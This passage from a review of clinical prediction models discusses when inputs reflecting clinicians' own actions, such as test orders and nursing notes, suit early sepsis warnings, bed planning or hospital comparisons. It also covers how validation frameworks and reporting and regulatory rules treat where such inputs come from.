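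### Matching the evidence to the intended use

Yang and colleagues accept care-process signals for some purposes but not others. They ask developers to first state which patients the model is for, at what stage of care staff will use it, what it predicts and how far ahead. Developers then trace each important input to its origin, which may be routine monitoring, a protocol or a clinician's suspicion, and check that the input will be available at that stage in the hospital where the model will be used.

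A model for ranking patients who are already under investigation may legitimately use culture orders, but a hospital should not reuse it as an early warning system without new evidence. If developers want a model to warn staff before staff recognize a problem, they have to measure its performance before an event that stands in for that recognition, as the evaluation of ESM v2 at four health systems did.

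For the stronger claim that a model recognizes a change before clinicians do, Yang and colleagues require the separate reference standard described earlier. Their example is the third day after an operation to remove part of the pancreas. Reviewers use the observations, drain fluid and laboratory results available by 06:00 to judge whether the patient has departed from the expected recovery. The records include patients who never developed a complication, and a departure that resolves by itself still counts.

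The reference is necessary because a patient's present state cannot be determined from even perfect predictions of a later complication. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of a complication for one group of patients and a 70% risk for another. If every patient who has departed from the expected recovery gets the complication and nobody else does, then 30% of the first group and 70% of the second have departed. If 80% of those who have departed and 20% of the others get it, the shares are 17% and 83%, even though the predictions are the same.

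Yang and colleagues then propose three tests:

1. *Is the reference sound?* Reviewers must not see later care, outcomes or the model's output. To prevent hindsight, researchers can reveal a record step by step and lock each judgment, or give different reviewers different times from the same stay. They report how often reviewers disagree.
2. *Does the model agree with the reference?* Researchers measure how well it ranks patients, whether its probabilities are accurate and how many false alerts it produces per unit of patient time.
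3. *Do its alerts come first?* Among patients whose departure clinicians later recognized, researchers report how many had an alert before the recognition proxy and how long before. They repeat this with other proxies.

The framework is coherent, but Yang and colleagues analyzed no data, so they could not show how often reviewers would agree or how long the reviews would take. As a rough estimate, one reviewer spending five minutes on each of 24 time points for 200 patients would need 400 hours, and having a second reviewer repeat a fifth of the reviews would add 80. At the sepsis rate of about 3% in the ESM v2 study, 200 randomly chosen patients would include only about six cases. Researchers would have to select extra cases and weight the results to correct for the oversampling, which the framework allows.

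The third test also excludes patients whose deterioration clinicians never recognized, because these patients have no recognition time. They are the patients Valley wants a model to find. Detecting them counts in a model's favor in the second test but not in the third, so a developer who reported only lead times would leave out what may be the model's greatest benefit.

The full procedure therefore seems realistic for a few important models and excessive for most others. Stating the stage of care at which a model will be used, and testing it on data recorded before a proxy event, takes much less work because it needs only existing records with reliable timestamps.

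### Four questions, three uses

Much of the dispute is about who receives the prediction, whether that person already has the information, whether clinicians' behavior will stay stable, and what the model has to improve on. The answers are different for an early sepsis warning, a hospital bed forecast, and a comparison of hospitals' death rates.

| Question | Early sepsis warning | Bed planning | Comparing hospitals |
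|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the prediction? | Doctors and nurses | A bed manager | Health officials or hospital leaders |
| Do they already have the information? | The person who acted does, but colleagues may not | Usually not | No |
| Will behavior stay stable? | Doubtful, since alerts can prompt orders | More likely | Doubtful, since hospitals may gain by ordering more |
| What must the model improve on? | Clinicians' own judgment | The current forecast | A comparison without care-process signals |

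Both sides agree that a sepsis warning does not help the clinician whose action triggered it. Rossetti and colleagues write of their system that "the nurse is already aware that the patient is at risk." They explain in the trial protocol that the benefit has to come from informing colleagues, such as doctors who divide their time among several units. Similarly, an alert based on a culture order could help an emergency team that had not seen the patient, but not the doctor who placed the order.

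A hospital could instead ask nurses directly how worried they are. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four hospital units rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift and whenever it changed. Their ratings, collected over 31,159 patient-shifts (about nine per hospital stay), predicted deterioration within 24 hours. Rossetti and colleagues object that such ratings add to nurses' paperwork, whereas CONCERN uses records that nurses already keep. That is an advantage, but comparing CONCERN with vital-sign scores can't show whether it predicts better than the nurses' own ratings. A trial that showed doctors the nurses' ratings on some wards and the CONCERN score on others would be more informative.

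Bed planning is the easiest case for using clinicians' behavior. The manager needs to know how many patients will need an intensive care bed tomorrow, and it doesn't matter whether a doctor already expects a particular transfer. Because the manager does not order tests, the forecast is less likely to change the orders it relies on. The remaining danger is a change in testing policy. If the hospital began testing everyone and the model overestimated risk by 10 percentage points, as in Groenwold's simulation, a manager who added up the risks of 100 patients would prepare ten beds too many. Regularly comparing the forecast with the actual number would soon reveal the error.

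Using clinician behavior as an input is hardest to defend when comparing hospitals, even though the comparison doesn't require an early warning. Officials usually divide a hospital's actual deaths by the number a model predicts for patients like its own. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 equally sick patients, with 50 deaths at each. A model assigns a 10% risk of death to patients with a lactate order and 3% to the others.

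| | Patients with a lactate order | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 51 | 50 | 0.98 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 37 | 50 | 1.35 |

Hospital B appears to have 35% more deaths than expected only because its doctors order fewer tests. It could improve its figure by ordering more, without helping any patients. The model could also hide poor care, because patients who deteriorate after a delay in treatment get more tests, which raises their predicted risk. A model used to compare hospitals should use the patient's condition on arrival and exclude what the hospital did afterward, even if that makes it less accurate.

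### Reporting and regulatory rules on inputs

Existing guidelines cover the timing of inputs better than their origin. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting prediction models, requires authors to define each input and state how and when it was measured. Reviewers who use PROBAST, a risk-of-bias tool since updated as PROBAST+AI, ask whether every input would be available when clinicians use the model. A diagnosis code entered after discharge would fail that check, but the surgical patient's culture order would pass it at 11:00, and nobody would have to report why her doctor placed it.

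Yang and colleagues present their list as a complement to TRIPOD+AI and to DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early clinical tests of decision-support systems. Six items on their list apply to every model, including items on where the key inputs come from and how they relate to clinical judgment. Another 18 apply to claims about recognizing a change or to alerts that prompt action. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* similarly recommends documenting why data are missing from a dataset and whether the reasons differ between groups. Developers are not required to follow either set of recommendations.

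Regulators also address the origin of data, but more broadly. The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes developers of high-risk systems responsible for managing how their data is collected and where it comes from. In 2022 guidance on decision-support software, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended telling users which inputs the software needs, how to obtain them and why they are relevant. A developer could satisfy either document by naming the hospital and describing the laboratory test, without saying whether staff ordered the test routinely or because they were worried.
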